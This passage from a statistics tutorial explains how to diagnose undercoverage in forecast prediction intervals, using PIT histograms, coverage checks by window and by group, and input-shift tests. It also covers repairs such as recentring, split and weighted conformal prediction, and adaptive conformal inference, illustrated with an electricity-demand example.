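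A root mean square also combines bias and spread. Errors centred on zero with a standard deviation of 12.5 and errors centred on 7.5 with a standard deviation of 10 both have a root mean square of 12.5 (7.5² + 10² = 12.5²), and both give 88% coverage.

### Counting misses above and below

If the spread has grown, the 29 misses should split roughly 15 to 14 between the two sides of the interval. If demand has risen by 7.5, about 28 should be above it and one below. The examples with 68% and 67% coverage in the section on regime changes differed in the same way. When misses are equally likely on either side, 29 independent misses split 21 to 8 or more unevenly only 2.4% of the time. Misses that come in runs are not independent, and a single heatwave could produce ten on the same side.

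One-sided misses don't prove that the forecasts are biased, because skewed errors can put every miss on one side even when they average zero. The analyst should therefore check the average error too. An even split doesn't rule out bias either, since a model that forecasts too low on hot days and too high on cold ones can have equal numbers of misses above and below.

### Drawing the PIT histogram

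Counting misses uses only the outcomes outside the interval, while PIT values use every outcome. With a forecast of 500, an s of 10 and demand of 512, the PIT value is Φ(1.2) = 0.885, which is the forecast probability that demand would be 512 or less. If the forecasts are calibrated, each tenth of the range from 0 to 1 should contain about a tenth of the PIT values.

The table shows what different faults do to a ten-bin histogram. The figures are calculated for normal errors.

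| Fault | Shape | Lowest bin | Middle two bins | Highest bin | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Even | 10% | 20% | 10% | 95% |
| s is 80% of the true σ | U | 15% | 16% | 15% | 88% |
| s is 125% of the true σ | Hump | 5% | 25% | 5% | 98.6% |
| Outcomes average 0.75σ above forecast | Slope | 2% | 15% | 30% | 88% |
| Outcomes average 1σ above forecast on half of days, 1σ below on the rest | U | 20% | 12% | 20% | 83% |

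The direction of the slope is easy to get backwards. PIT values cluster near 1 when the forecasts are too low and near 0 when they are too high, according to the documentation of Stan, a statistical software project.

Gneiting and colleagues write that a U-shaped histogram "often" means the forecast distributions are too narrow, but biases in opposite directions can also produce a U. This happens in the last row of the table, where s equals the true σ on any given day. A slope is less ambiguous, though lopsided errors can also produce an uneven histogram.

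A histogram can show faults that are missed when only one nominal level is checked. Gneiting and colleagues examined 5,136 forecasts of wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind energy centre in the north-western United States. One method, a standard autoregression with normal errors, had 90% intervals that covered 90.4% of outcomes, so its distribution would have seemed right to anyone who checked only that level. Its 50% intervals, however, covered 55.6% of outcomes.

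They found 10 or 20 bins generally adequate. Neither is quite enough for 95% intervals, because the limits are at PIT values of 0.025 and 0.975, which fall inside the end bins. Forty bins would match the limits, but with 250 forecasts each bin would hold only about six values. If a forecaster published only 95% limits, the analyst has just three bins (below, inside and above the interval) and must assume a distribution to draw a finer histogram.

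### How uneven a histogram can be by chance

With 250 independent forecasts and ten bins, a calibrated forecaster will average 25 values per bin, with a standard deviation of √(250 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 4.7. A particular bin will hold between 16 and 34 values about 95% of the time. But the chance that at least one of the ten falls outside that range is close to 40%, so an analyst who reacts to every unusual bin will often look for a fault that doesn't exist.

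Simultaneous bands solve this by setting the false-alarm rate for the whole graph. *Simultaneous Inference Bands for Autocorrelations* (2025) gives a simple formula for graphs whose points are independent. For ten points, it replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 2.80. Histogram bins are slightly dependent, because a value in one bin cannot be in another, but the formula is close enough to illustrate the effect. The range for each bin becomes 12 to 38.

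*Simultaneous inference bands for the PIT histogram*, a 2026 Bundesbank discussion paper by Demetrescu, Kießner and Knüppel, provides bands that let an analyst assess all the histogram's bins together and still know how often a calibrated forecaster would fail. *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit* (2021) had already used binomial distributions to build similar bands for the cumulative distribution of PIT values, the proportion at or below each level. Many people find a histogram easier to read, since a U or a slope is visible at a glance.

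The wider bands make faults harder to detect. If s is 80% of σ, the expected count in each end bin is 38, at the edge of its band, and at least one of the two counts would fall outside about three-quarters of the time. Kupiec's coverage test would detect the same fault 97% of the time, so the histogram is more useful for identifying the kind of fault than for establishing that one exists.

All of this assumes independent PIT values, but forecasts more than one step ahead usually overlap, which can make their PIT values dependent. *Evaluating the Calibration of Multi-Step-Ahead Density Forecasts Using Raw Moments* (2012) includes a histogram of 385 two-month-ahead forecasts of the Swiss franc–dollar exchange rate. Its top bin, which covers a tenth of the range, contains too few values, but the gap may not be significant. If the forecasts were monthly, and each error was the sum of two independent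 monthly shocks of equal size, neighbouring errors would have a correlation of 0.5. The standard deviation of the count in the top bin would then be 22% larger than for independent forecasts, and the bands should be wider to match. The discussion paper of the same name (Knüppel, 2011) proposes a test that allows for this dependence. It uses raw moments, which are averages of a variable's powers. For evenly spread PIT values, the average should be 1/2 and the average square 1/3.

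PIT values can also be dependent when forecasts don't overlap. Lis (2026), in *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform*, warns against treating percentiles calculated from a sample of past data as independent, evenly spread values. Suppose a forecaster uses the same 99 past errors as the error distribution for all 250 forecasts. If those errors are unusually small, every forecast is too narrow. Because the forecasts share the same errors, the count in each bin has a standard deviation of 8.8 instead of 4.7, so standard bands are only about half as wide as they should be. Forecasters who refit their models as new data arrive also need tests that account for refitting. Ganics and Puig Codina, in *Simple Tests for the Correct Specification of Conditional Predictive Densities*, propose a framework that covers models refitted on growing or moving windows, as well as series whose behaviour changes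 over time.

### Faulty forecasts with an even histogram

Even a perfectly flat histogram doesn't show that the individual forecasts are right. Two more forecasters in Gneiting and colleagues' simulation, which also included the ideal and climatological weather forecasters, illustrate this. "Hamill's forecaster", named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, gives each day's forecast to one of three students at random. One student centres the forecast half a standard deviation too high, and another centres it half a standard deviation too low. The third gets the centre right but makes the standard deviation 30% too large. The "unfocused" forecaster mixes equal parts of the correct distribution and a copy shifted up or down at random by one standard deviation.

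| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Length of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 |

All four PIT histograms were nearly flat over 10,000 forecasts, although every forecast from Hamill's students was wrong. The students' errors cancel out almost exactly. Each biased student's 95% intervals cover 92.1% of outcomes and the third student's cover 98.9%, for an average of 94.4%.

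An analyst who knew which student had made each forecast could draw a histogram for each of the three students. One would slope up, one would slope down and one would have a hump. In practice, the analyst has to guess how to divide the record, and the obvious first choices are by time and by the inputs.

### Coverage over a moving window

Suppose the utility's intervals cover every outcome for 250 days and then 90% of outcomes for the next 250. There are 25 misses in 500 days, so overall coverage is exactly 95%, even though the intervals were too long in the first period and too short in the second. A plot of coverage over the last 100 forecasts, updated daily, would show the change.

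In *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, Cho and Matteson (2026) tested three pretrained forecasting models. On several series, the models' intervals often had close to the right coverage overall but alternated between covering too much and too little. For daily Capital Bikeshare rentals, the models issued 80% intervals up to 16 days ahead. Errors were larger in summer, when demand peaked, and coverage over 100 consecutive forecasts sometimes fell below 60%.

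They summarize the variation with the rolling-window root mean squared coverage error:

RMSCE = √[average over all windows of (coverage in the window − nominal level)²]

In the utility's example, coverage is 5 points too high in one half and 5 points too low in the other, so the RMSCE is about 5 points. With windows of 100 forecasts, chance raises it slightly, to 5.4 (leaving out windows that include days from both halves).

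Even correct intervals have an RMSCE above zero. With windows of 100 independent forecasts, chance alone produces an RMSCE of 2.2 points at the 95% level and 4.0 at the 80% level. In one of Cho and Matteson's datasets, the three models' 80% intervals had an RMSCE of 7.3 to 8.3 points for forecasts one to four steps ahead. If the windows contained 100 forecasts, as in the bike-rental plot, chance alone would produce about half of that.

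Coverage measured over a shorter window reacts faster to a change but is noisier. If 500 independent forecasts with correct 95% intervals are divided into ten blocks of 50, there is a 32% chance that at least one block has coverage of 88% or less. A moving window includes many more than ten stretches, so its lowest coverage is even more likely to look alarming by chance.

The timing of a drop in coverage suggests its cause. A sudden, lasting drop suggests a regime change or a more routine change, such as a new weather provider. A drop every summer suggests a problem with the inputs. With only one summer of data, the analyst can't tell a seasonal pattern from a permanent change that started in June.

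### Coverage within groups

The next step is to group the forecasts by the value of each input and compute coverage within each group. The analyst should do the same for variables that might affect the outcome but are not in the model. With these checks, the utility would discover that its intervals cover only 68% of very hot days, or almost no days when the steelworks runs its furnace.

*A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) divides the error in a conformal method's coverage within a group into three parts. The method may have learned its measure of error imperfectly, it may have had too few calibration cases, or the group may need a different interval width from the one the method uses. More data help with the first two, but the third can remain however much data the forecaster has.

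Small groups produce many false alarms. In a group of 25 forecasts with correct 95% intervals, four or more misses occur 3.4% of the time. An analyst who splits the forecasts into five such groups by each of ten variables checks 50 groups. If the groups were independent, at least one would have four or more misses 82% of the time. Requiring six or more misses reduces that chance to about 6%.

Regression can replace the arbitrary groups. The method in *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms* (2021) works as follows:

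1. Compute the PIT value of each test case.
2. Choose a level, such as 0.025, and record whether each PIT value is at or below it.
3. Fit a regression that predicts this yes-or-no result from the inputs. At any input value, the prediction should equal the level.
4. Repeat for many levels to get a PIT histogram for that particular input value.

Refitting the regression to data simulated from a calibrated model gives a confidence band. The result depends on the regression, which may smooth over a narrow problem such as the steelworks' furnace days.

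The analyst should not group forecasts by outcome, because this can make good intervals look bad. Even the ideal weather forecaster's 95% intervals cover only 74% of days when the outcome is 3, because an outcome that extreme usually needs a large random error as well as a high mean. Dividing days into high and low actual demand would have the same effect.

### Patterns in the errors

Coverage is a crude measure because it leaves out the size of each error. Suppose a candidate variable has standard deviation 1 and each unit of it adds 0.3 to demand, while the noise also has standard deviation 1. Even when the variable is two units above average, coverage is 92%, and reliably detecting the drop from 95% would take several hundred such days. But the errors have a correlation of 0.29 with the variable, far outside the ±0.12 range that chance would usually produce over 250 independent days.

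Some variables affect only the size of the errors, so the analyst should also test squared errors against each candidate variable. If interval lengths vary from day to day, the analyst can divide each error by that day's s to make the errors comparable. For forecasts that aren't normal, the analyst can instead convert each PIT value p to Φ⁻¹(p), the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

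The errors may also be correlated with past errors. Good day-ahead forecasts don't have this autocorrelation, because yesterday's error was known when the forecaster made today's forecast. Autocorrelation therefore suggests that the model omits a slowly changing input or hasn't adapted to a shift in level. When forecasts overlap, only correlation that lasts beyond the forecast horizon suggests a problem.

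Autocorrelation plots have the same multiple-comparisons problem as histograms. For 250 observations, a common default in the statistical language R plots 23 lags. With the usual 95% band for each lag, a series with no autocorrelation has at least one lag outside the band 69% of the time (1 − 0.95²³). A simultaneous band for all 23 lags widens the limits from ±0.12 to ±0.19. *Simultaneous Inference Bands for Autocorrelations* recommends a different version when the variance changes over time, as it does in many records an analyst would want to diagnose.

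Candidate causes that change slowly need particular caution because they can correlate with the errors by chance. If the errors and an unrelated candidate each have a correlation of 0.9 with their own previous value, 250 days of data give only about as much information about the correlation between them as 26 independent days would. A correlation of 0.35 would then be unremarkable. With enough candidates, an analyst will find one that happened to rise when the errors did. The best protection against such coincidences is to test the relationship on later data.

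### Rerunning the forecasts with realised inputs

If the model runs on forecast inputs, the analyst can rerun it for the same days with the input values recorded later, which produces ex post forecasts. The coefficients and interval lengths must stay the same so that only the inputs change.

Suppose coverage rises from 83% to 95% when recorded temperatures replace the forecasts, as it would in the earlier example of half-degree errors. The error variance falls from 200 to 100, so errors in the temperature forecasts account for half of the variance and all of the shortfall in coverage. If coverage stays at 83%, something other than the temperature forecasts is causing the shortfall.

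Replacing forecast temperatures with recorded ones can give a misleading result when two errors offset each other. Suppose the weather forecasts are consistently half a degree too warm, and demand at any given temperature has risen by 10 megawatt-hours. If the model adds 20 megawatt-hours per degree, the two biases cancel. Using the recorded temperatures would remove only the first bias, leaving the demand forecasts 10 megawatt-hours too low and making coverage worse, even though the recorded temperatures are correct.

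The test also assumes that the analyst fitted the model to recorded inputs. If the analyst instead fitted it to archived weather forecasts, the rerun would usually raise coverage above 95% even if those forecasts had caused no shortfall.

### Testing whether the inputs have moved

Comparing the average and spread of each input in the two periods can miss a change in how inputs combine, such as hot days that used to be dry becoming humid. A classifier, a model that predicts which of two groups a case belongs to, can test all the inputs together:

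1. Label each day's inputs "training" or "test", with equal numbers of each, and leave out the date and the outcome.
2. Fit a classifier to part of this data.
3. Measure its accuracy on the rest.

If the inputs have the same distribution in both periods, a classifier trained to tell the periods apart should be right about 50% of the time. With 500 independent days held out for testing, accuracy above about 54% would be unusual. If the mean of a single normally distributed input has shifted by one standard deviation, the best possible classifier is right 69% of the time.

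Consecutive days have similar weather, so a flexible classifier may be able to tell almost any two periods apart. The analyst should therefore run the same test on the first and second halves of the training period. If the classifier separates the two halves just as easily, its result for the test period is not evidence that anything new happened in that period.

High accuracy doesn't show that the shift caused the undercoverage. To estimate the shift's effect, the analyst can average the groups' coverage on held-out training data, weighting each group by its frequency in the test period. In the earlier example, where three summer days in ten were very hot, this gave 89%. If actual coverage is also about 89%, the input shift alone would account for the shortfall. If it is 80%, the additional nine points must come from lower coverage within the groups, so something else has changed too.

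The calculation fails when the new inputs are outside the training range, because there is no past coverage for them. Low accuracy doesn't rule out a change in an omitted input or in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome.

### From pattern to cause

Several causes can operate at once, and their patterns then overlap. For example, a rise in both level and variance produces a lopsided U. The analyst should account for residual optimism and input errors first, because the checks for these measure their size directly, and then look for patterns in what remains.

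An analyst cannot tell some causes apart without more data, and sometimes two causes differ only in what the analyst has recorded. For example, when a factory expands, an analyst who has its production figures sees an omitted input whose average has moved, while one who lacks them sees a change in level. The table's third column lists the pairs of causes that the analyst cannot tell apart without the data in the fourth.

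| Pattern | Likely cause | Indistinguishable from | Data needed to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| New errors exceed residuals by a similar amount from the first forecast onwards, with misses on both sides | Residual optimism | Variance change soon after fitting | Rolling-origin errors from within the training period |
| Errors vary with a candidate variable, often with coverage near 95% overall but low at some of its values | Omitted input | Level change, if the input's average has moved, or variance change, if it has become more erratic | A record of the omitted input in both periods |
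| Coverage recovers when realised inputs replace forecast ones | Forecast input | Variance change, if the input forecasts have become less accurate | Realised inputs, and the input forecasts as first issued |
| A classifier separates the two periods, and misses are concentrated at input values that were rare in training | Input shift | A changed relationship at those values | Outcomes at the same input values from both periods |
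| Misses start at a particular date, mostly on one side, and the PIT histogram slopes | Level change | Omitted input whose average has moved | A record of the omitted input in both periods |
| Misses increase from a particular date on both sides, the PIT histogram is U-shaped and the average error is near zero | Variance change | Omitted input that has become more erratic, or less accurate input forecasts | A record of the omitted input, or realised inputs for a rerun |

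## Repairing the intervals

Widening an interval enough restores 95% coverage whatever caused the shortfall, but it often makes the interval wider than necessary. Suppose the utility's demand has risen by 15 megawatt-hours, or 1.5 standard deviations, since it fitted its model. If the utility leaves its forecasts unchanged, the upper limit must be 1.5 + 1.645 = 3.145 standard deviations above the forecast for only 5% of outcomes to exceed that limit. A symmetric interval then extends 31.4 megawatt-hours either side of the forecast. If the utility adds 15 megawatt-hours to every forecast instead, the original 19.6 megawatt-hours either side is enough.

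| Repair | Half-length (MWh) | Coverage | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 68% | 123 |
| Lengthen the interval | 31.4 | 95% | 71 |
| Recentre it | 19.6 | 95% | 47 |

Lengthening also leaves the point forecast 15 too low, so the utility would still buy too little power on most days.

In practice the utility doesn't know that the shift is 15 and has to estimate it from its errors since the change. If it adds the average of the last k errors to the forecast, the error variance becomes 10² × (1 + 1/k). The half-length then has to be 21.5 with five errors and 27.7 with one, both shorter than the 31.4 needed without recentring. Recentring on a single error gives a shorter interval than lengthening alone whenever the shift is larger than about 1.1 standard deviations. But when nothing has changed, recentring on a single error adds noise and raises the half-length needed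 from 19.6 to 27.7.

Recentring does nothing for a change in variability, so the right repair depends on the cause:

| Cause | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Residual optimism | Set the length from rolling-origin errors | Refitting the model at many past dates |
| Omitted input | Add it to the model | A record of it, and its future values |
| Forecast input | Train on archived forecasts, or simulate the input's error | A comparable archive, or assumptions about the errors |
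| Input shift | Give more weight to past errors at similar inputs | Fewer useful errors |
| Level change | Recentre on recent errors | Noise in the estimated shift |
| Changed coefficient | Refit on recent data | Fewer observations for each coefficient |
| Variance change | Reset the length from recent errors | A less precise length |

### Changing the model

Adding a missing input can shorten the intervals and improve their coverage in particular cases. In the steelworks example, an interval that ignored the furnace extended 32.3 megawatt-hours either side of the forecast and missed demand on almost every furnace day. If the steelworks shares its schedule, the utility can add 60 megawatt-hours to the forecast on furnace days and use a half-length of 19.6 on the others. With 250 days of data, it has only about 12 furnace days for estimating the 60, so the half-length on those days should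 be 19.6 × √(1 + 1/12) = 20.4.

This repair depends on knowing the input in advance. If the utility has to forecast it, adding it helps only when the forecast's error variance is smaller than the input's own variance. The input must also have varied during training. If a factory ran at constant output for years and then expanded, the utility has no past data on how the factory's output affects demand.

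Refitting on recent data corrects for changes in the coefficients as well as the level, but the forecaster has to choose how far back to go. Suppose the level rose by 1.5 standard deviations 20 days ago, and the forecaster estimates a constant average from the last 100 days. The estimate is still 1.2 standard deviations too low. The jump also makes s, the residual standard deviation, 17% larger, which widens the intervals, but they still cover only 86%. Using only the last 20 days removes the bias. This does almost no harm when estimating a constant average, but a regression with 10 coefficients fitted to 20 days would have residuals only 58% as large as its errors on new days, and intervals based on those residuals would cover 74%. When only the level has moved, it is better to re-estimate the intercept and keep the old slopes.

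Averaging over several models helps when the forecaster doesn't know which one is right. Suppose two equally plausible models forecast 490 and 510, each with an s of 10. A forecaster who picks one at random has a 50% chance of centering the interval 20 away from the right model's forecast, and coverage averages 72%. The combined forecast is 500, and its variance is the average model variance plus the variance between the forecasts, 100 + 100 = 200. The half-length is 27.7, and coverage is 96% if either model is right. However, the interval is 41% longer than either model's, and the forecaster has to maintain both models. Averaging gives little protection against a failure the models share, such as a missing input or a new level that neither model reflects.

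### Split conformal prediction

All these repairs still need a length for the final interval. Split conformal prediction sets it without assuming that the errors are normal or that the model is right:

1. Divide the past data into a training set and a calibration set of n cases.
2. Fit the model to the training set only.
3. Forecast each calibration case and record the absolute error, ignoring its sign.
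4. Sort the n errors and take the one in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
5. For a new case, issue the interval from forecast − q to forecast + q.

With 99 calibration cases, q is the 95th smallest error. If q is 21.3 and the forecast is 500, the interval runs from 478.7 to 521.3. With fewer than 19 cases, the required position is larger than the number of cases, and only an infinite interval keeps the guarantee.

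The guarantee assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as when they are independent draws from one distribution. If so, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among itself and the 99 calibration errors, and it has a 95% chance of being one of the 95 smallest. This holds even for a bad model, because its large calibration errors make the interval longer.

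The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. Across calibration sets of 99 errors, true coverage varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. Splitting the data also leaves less for fitting the model. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative, full conformal prediction, which uses all the data but has to refit the model for every candidate value of the new outcome.

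The rank argument fails when the new case comes from a different distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a website whose daily traffic permanently triples after a viral video. Errors from before the video provide almost no information about errors after it. If the utility's demand rose by 15, conformal intervals would lose about as much coverage as the standard ones.

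Neighbouring values in a time series are related, so the series is never strictly exchangeable. Stocker and colleagues show that coverage still stays close to nominal if the series keeps the same distribution over time and the dependence between values fades quickly as the time between them grows.

Conformal intervals built from absolute errors are symmetric around the forecast, so updating the calibration errors after the level of the series rises widens the interval on both sides. If the forecaster instead ranks the signed errors and takes the lower and upper limits from them, the update also recentres the interval.

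### Weighting past errors by their inputs

In 2019 Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a version of conformal prediction for input shift. Oancea (2026), in *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*, gives the formula. Let r(x) be the likelihood ratio, meaning how common the input value x is in the new period divided by how common it was in the calibration data. If x₀ is the new case's input, the weight on past error i is

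wᵢ = r(xᵢ) / [r(x₁) + … + r(xₙ) + r(x₀)]

The new case also gets a weight, with r(x₀) as the numerator. Its error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The half-length q is the smallest past error such that the past errors no larger than q have a total weight of at least 0.95.

In the utility's hot summer, very hot days go from one in ten to three in ten. Their ratio is 0.3/0.1 = 3, and the ratio for ordinary days is 0.7/0.9 = 0.78, so each hot-day error counts almost four times as much as an ordinary one. If errors are normally distributed on each kind of day and the original half-length was 19.6, weighting increases it to about 27.4 and raises coverage from 89% back to 95%. The 95% is still marginal coverage, averaged over all days, with 99.9% of ordinary days covered and 84% of very hot ones.

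Using a half-length of 16.5 on ordinary days and 38.6 on hot days would cover 95% of outcomes on each kind of day, with an average half-length of only 23.1 across all days. But 100 calibration days include only about ten hot ones, and conformal prediction needs at least 19 for a 95% interval.

Weighting also makes the calibration set less informative. Its effective size, by a standard measure, (Σr)²/Σr², is 69 here instead of 100. If the new inputs are very rare in the calibration data, the method cannot give a finite interval. In this example, a day with a ratio above about 5.3 would have more than 5% of the total weight itself, so its interval would be infinite. That is inconvenient, but less misleading than a short interval for conditions the model has hardly seen.

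The method requires the relationship between inputs and outcome to stay the same. If households have bought more air conditioners, errors from past hot days no longer represent the errors to expect on this year's hot days, and giving them more weight doesn't help.

It also requires the ratio, which forecasters usually have to estimate. They can use the classifier that tests whether the inputs have moved. If p(x) is its estimated probability that a case comes from the new period, then

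r(x) = [p(x) / (1 − p(x))] × (number of old cases / number of new cases)

With equal numbers, a probability of 0.75 gives a ratio of 3.

Estimating the ratio weakens the guarantee. In *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) studied the case where forecasters have outcomes from an old population but only inputs from a new one. Suppose a method guarantees, with 95% confidence and for any input shift, that it will miss at most 5% of outcomes in the new population. They prove that its prediction sets must include almost any conceivable outcome at least 90% of the time, which makes them useless. Their own method reaches the guaranteed coverage only as the sample grows.

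In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), Correia and Louizos learn the weights from the new inputs without estimating the ratio. They tested this mainly on image classification, where a model can score every possible label in advance, whereas a demand forecaster has no such list of outcomes.

### Weighting recent errors

Barber and colleagues avoid the ratio by choosing the weights in advance. A common choice is to multiply the weight by a constant ρ, slightly below 1, for each step back in time. The latest error gets ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on, while the new case gets 1. After dividing the weights by their total, the forecaster finds q as before.

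Their main theorem limits how much coverage can fall short:

coverage ≥ 0.95 − Σ wᵢdᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight on case i after this division. The distance dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of all the errors would change if case i and the new case swapped places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event, so it ranges from 0 to 1. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the weighted intervals lose no coverage. Otherwise the loss is small if the cases that differ most from the new one have little weight.

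For independent cases the theorem gives two simple results:

- If the distribution changed k observations ago and has been stable since, the loss is at most ρᵏ.
- If the distribution drifts by at most ε per step, measured by total variation distance, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.99, a change 100 observations ago could reduce coverage by up to 37 points, and this maximum loss falls below 5 points only after 299 observations. With ρ = 0.98, the maximum loss falls below 5 points after 149 observations, but the weighted errors are worth only about 99 equally weighted ones, compared with 199 for ρ = 0.99. A ρ of 0.95 or less doesn't work for a 95% interval, because the new case's own weight would be above 5% and every interval would be infinite.

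These are worst cases, and nobody can calculate the actual loss of coverage from them because the distances are unknown. The theorem is more useful for deciding which errors to give weight to than for predicting coverage.

Barber and colleagues also ran simulations with 2,000 observations and four inputs. In one, the regression coefficients changed suddenly after 500 and 1,500 observations. In another they drifted steadily. A third test used real half-hourly data on electricity transfers between two Australian states. They refitted the model at every step and compared three versions of full conformal prediction with a nominal level of 90%:

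| Version | Sudden changes: coverage, length | Drift: coverage, length | Electricity: coverage, length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 83.5%, 5.99 | 83.8%, 3.73 | 85.2%, 0.565 |
| More weight on recent errors | 88.4%, 6.83 | 88.8%, 4.29 | 89.0%, 0.606 |
| More weight on recent data in the fit as well | 90.6%, 4.13 | 90.7%, 3.45 | 89.3%, 0.527 |

Reweighting the errors alone brought coverage close to 90% by making the intervals longer. When the model also gave recent data more weight, coverage was at least as good and the intervals were shorter than the original ones, by 31% when the changes were sudden. This difference has the same cause as the gap between 31.4 and 19.6 in the utility's example. When nothing changed, both kinds of weighting together made the intervals only about 3% longer.

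The intervals from the fully weighted version covered too much for a while after each sudden change. The model had already adapted, but large errors from before it adapted still had some weight.

### How long a window to use

A rolling window is a simpler way to favour recent errors. It gives equal weight to the last m errors and none to the rest. Halkiewicz (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence*, derives how m should grow with the length of the series, T. A short window gives a noisy estimate of the interval's length, and a long one includes outdated errors. For steady drift and errors with short memory, the limit on the coverage error is roughly

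A/√m + B × m/T

where A depends on the noise and B on the drift. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives m = (AT/2B)^(2/3). The best window is therefore proportional to T^(2/3), so a series eight times as long needs a window four times as long.

The rule gives the rate at which the window should grow, but not its length. In Halkiewicz's six real series, the best window ranged from 0.05 to 4.6 times T^(2/3). For daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, it was 17 days, the shortest tried, where T^(2/3) is 338. Share volatility changes quickly, so only the latest errors are a good guide to its current level. For European electricity load, the best window was 1,748 observations, where T^(2/3) is 377.

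How fast the best window grows also depends on what is assumed about drift. The term B × m/T is based on the assumption that total drift is the same however long the record is. If a utility's errors instead drift by the same amount every day, the term is a constant times m, and the best window doesn't grow as the record gets longer.

Halkiewicz tested the growth rate on 93 series from the M4 competition. The estimated exponent, after allowing for differences between yearly, monthly and other frequencies, was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.81). This is weak support for an exponent of two-thirds, because the candidate windows were multiples of T^(2/3), which pulls the estimate towards that value.

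The case for using some window is stronger. In 31 of 36 comparisons on the six real series, a rolling window gave a better interval score than the full history. The median improvement in those 31 was 12.3%. The full history scored better only in one-step forecasts of economic series, where drift mattered little. Halkiewicz recommends choosing m by comparing interval scores for several windows on held-out data.

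### Adaptive conformal inference

A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast can also adjust the interval's length after every hit and miss. Gibbs and Candès introduced this approach in 2021 under the name adaptive conformal inference. It replaces the fixed 5% miss rate with a target αₜ that changes daily:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (0.05 − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it covered, and γ is a step size the forecaster chooses. With γ = 0.01, a hit raises the target by 0.05 percentage points and slightly shortens the next interval, while a miss lowers the target by 0.95 points and lengthens the next interval. The half-lengths below assume a large calibration set of normal errors with a standard deviation of 10.

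| Day | Target miss rate | Half-length (MWh) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 19.6 | Hit |
| 2 | 5.05% | 19.6 | Hit |
| 3 | 5.10% | 19.5 | Miss |
| 4 | 4.15% | 20.4 | Miss |
| 5 | 3.20% | 21.4 | Hit |
| 6 | 3.25% | 21.4 | Miss |
| 7 | 2.30% | 22.7 | |

It takes 19 hits to cancel one miss, so the target stays level only if the intervals miss one outcome in 20. Adding up the updates over T days gives

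average miss rate − 0.05 = (first target − final target)/(γT)

The target can't move far outside the range from zero to one. If it drops below zero, the interval becomes infinite and can't miss, so the target rises again. If it goes above one, the interval is empty and always misses, so the target falls. The gap between the average miss rate and 5% is therefore at most (1 + 2γ)/(γT), however the data behave. No other method in this section has a guarantee that still holds after a regime change.

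The guarantee is weak over short periods. With γ = 0.01, the limit is 102/T, or 41 percentage points after 250 days. It falls to one point after 10,200 days, about 28 years. Actual coverage usually settles much sooner, but this is not guaranteed. Raising γ to 0.05 shortens the 28 years to six, but then two misses in a row push the target from 5% to below zero, which makes the next interval infinite.

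Because the guarantee concerns average coverage, it also permits periods when coverage is too low. Intervals that cover 98% of outcomes for nine months and 86% for the next three average 95%. The extra coverage in the first nine months does not help a grid operator who runs short of power in the last three. Oancea likewise notes that the method's theory allows coverage in particular periods to be far above or below the target.

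Some of these bad stretches are unavoidable because the method reacts only after it has missed. In the earlier example where demand rises by 1.5 standard deviations, if all the calibration errors come from before the rise, the target miss rate has to fall from 5% to about 0.17% before the interval reaches the necessary 31.4. With γ = 0.01, this takes about five more misses than usual. On average, the target takes about three weeks to reach 1%, and coverage is still 86% at that point. The utility could have recentred its forecasts after a few days and kept its shorter intervals.

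### Tests of the adaptive methods

In November 2025, Stocker and colleagues simulated 50 series whose average jumped by one noise standard deviation at the first test value. Each series had 300 values for training, 300 for calibration and 300 for testing. They kept the forecasting model fixed so that only the intervals could adapt. The nominal coverage was 90%.

| Method | Coverage after the shift |
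|---|---|
| Split conformal | About 84% |
| Split conformal with errors grouped in blocks | 81% to 84% |
| Last 50 calibration errors only | 81% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | About 90% |
| EnbPI | About 90% |
| Exponential or linear weights on recent errors | About 90% |

If the forecasts had not responded to the shift, coverage would have been 74% with normally distributed errors. The model forecast each value from previous ones, so its forecasts probably moved partway to the new level without refitting.

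Adaptive conformal inference recovered because it lengthened its intervals after misses. Ensemble batch prediction intervals (EnbPI) also recovered. This method averages models fitted to resampled data and keeps replacing its oldest errors with new ones. But Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* that it updates only the interval's length. The centre still comes from models that stay fixed after training, so EnbPI adjusts slowly to sudden changes.

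It is hard to explain why the methods with exponential and linear weights recovered. As Stocker and colleagues describe the experiment, these methods weighted only the 300 calibration errors, all from before the shift, so no choice of weights could have shown that the level had risen. The window of 50 errors had the same limitation and failed, as expected. Until someone explains the difference, this result is not a good reason to rely on weights without new outcomes.

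Results on real series are less clear. Oancea compared seven methods on 48 economic and financial series, including inflation in 27 European Union countries. Each method built one-step 90% intervals around the same fixed forecasting model. The table shows five of the methods, with rank 1 for the best interval score.

| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage on any series | Average rank by interval score |
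|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 78.1% | 52.4% | 5.56 |
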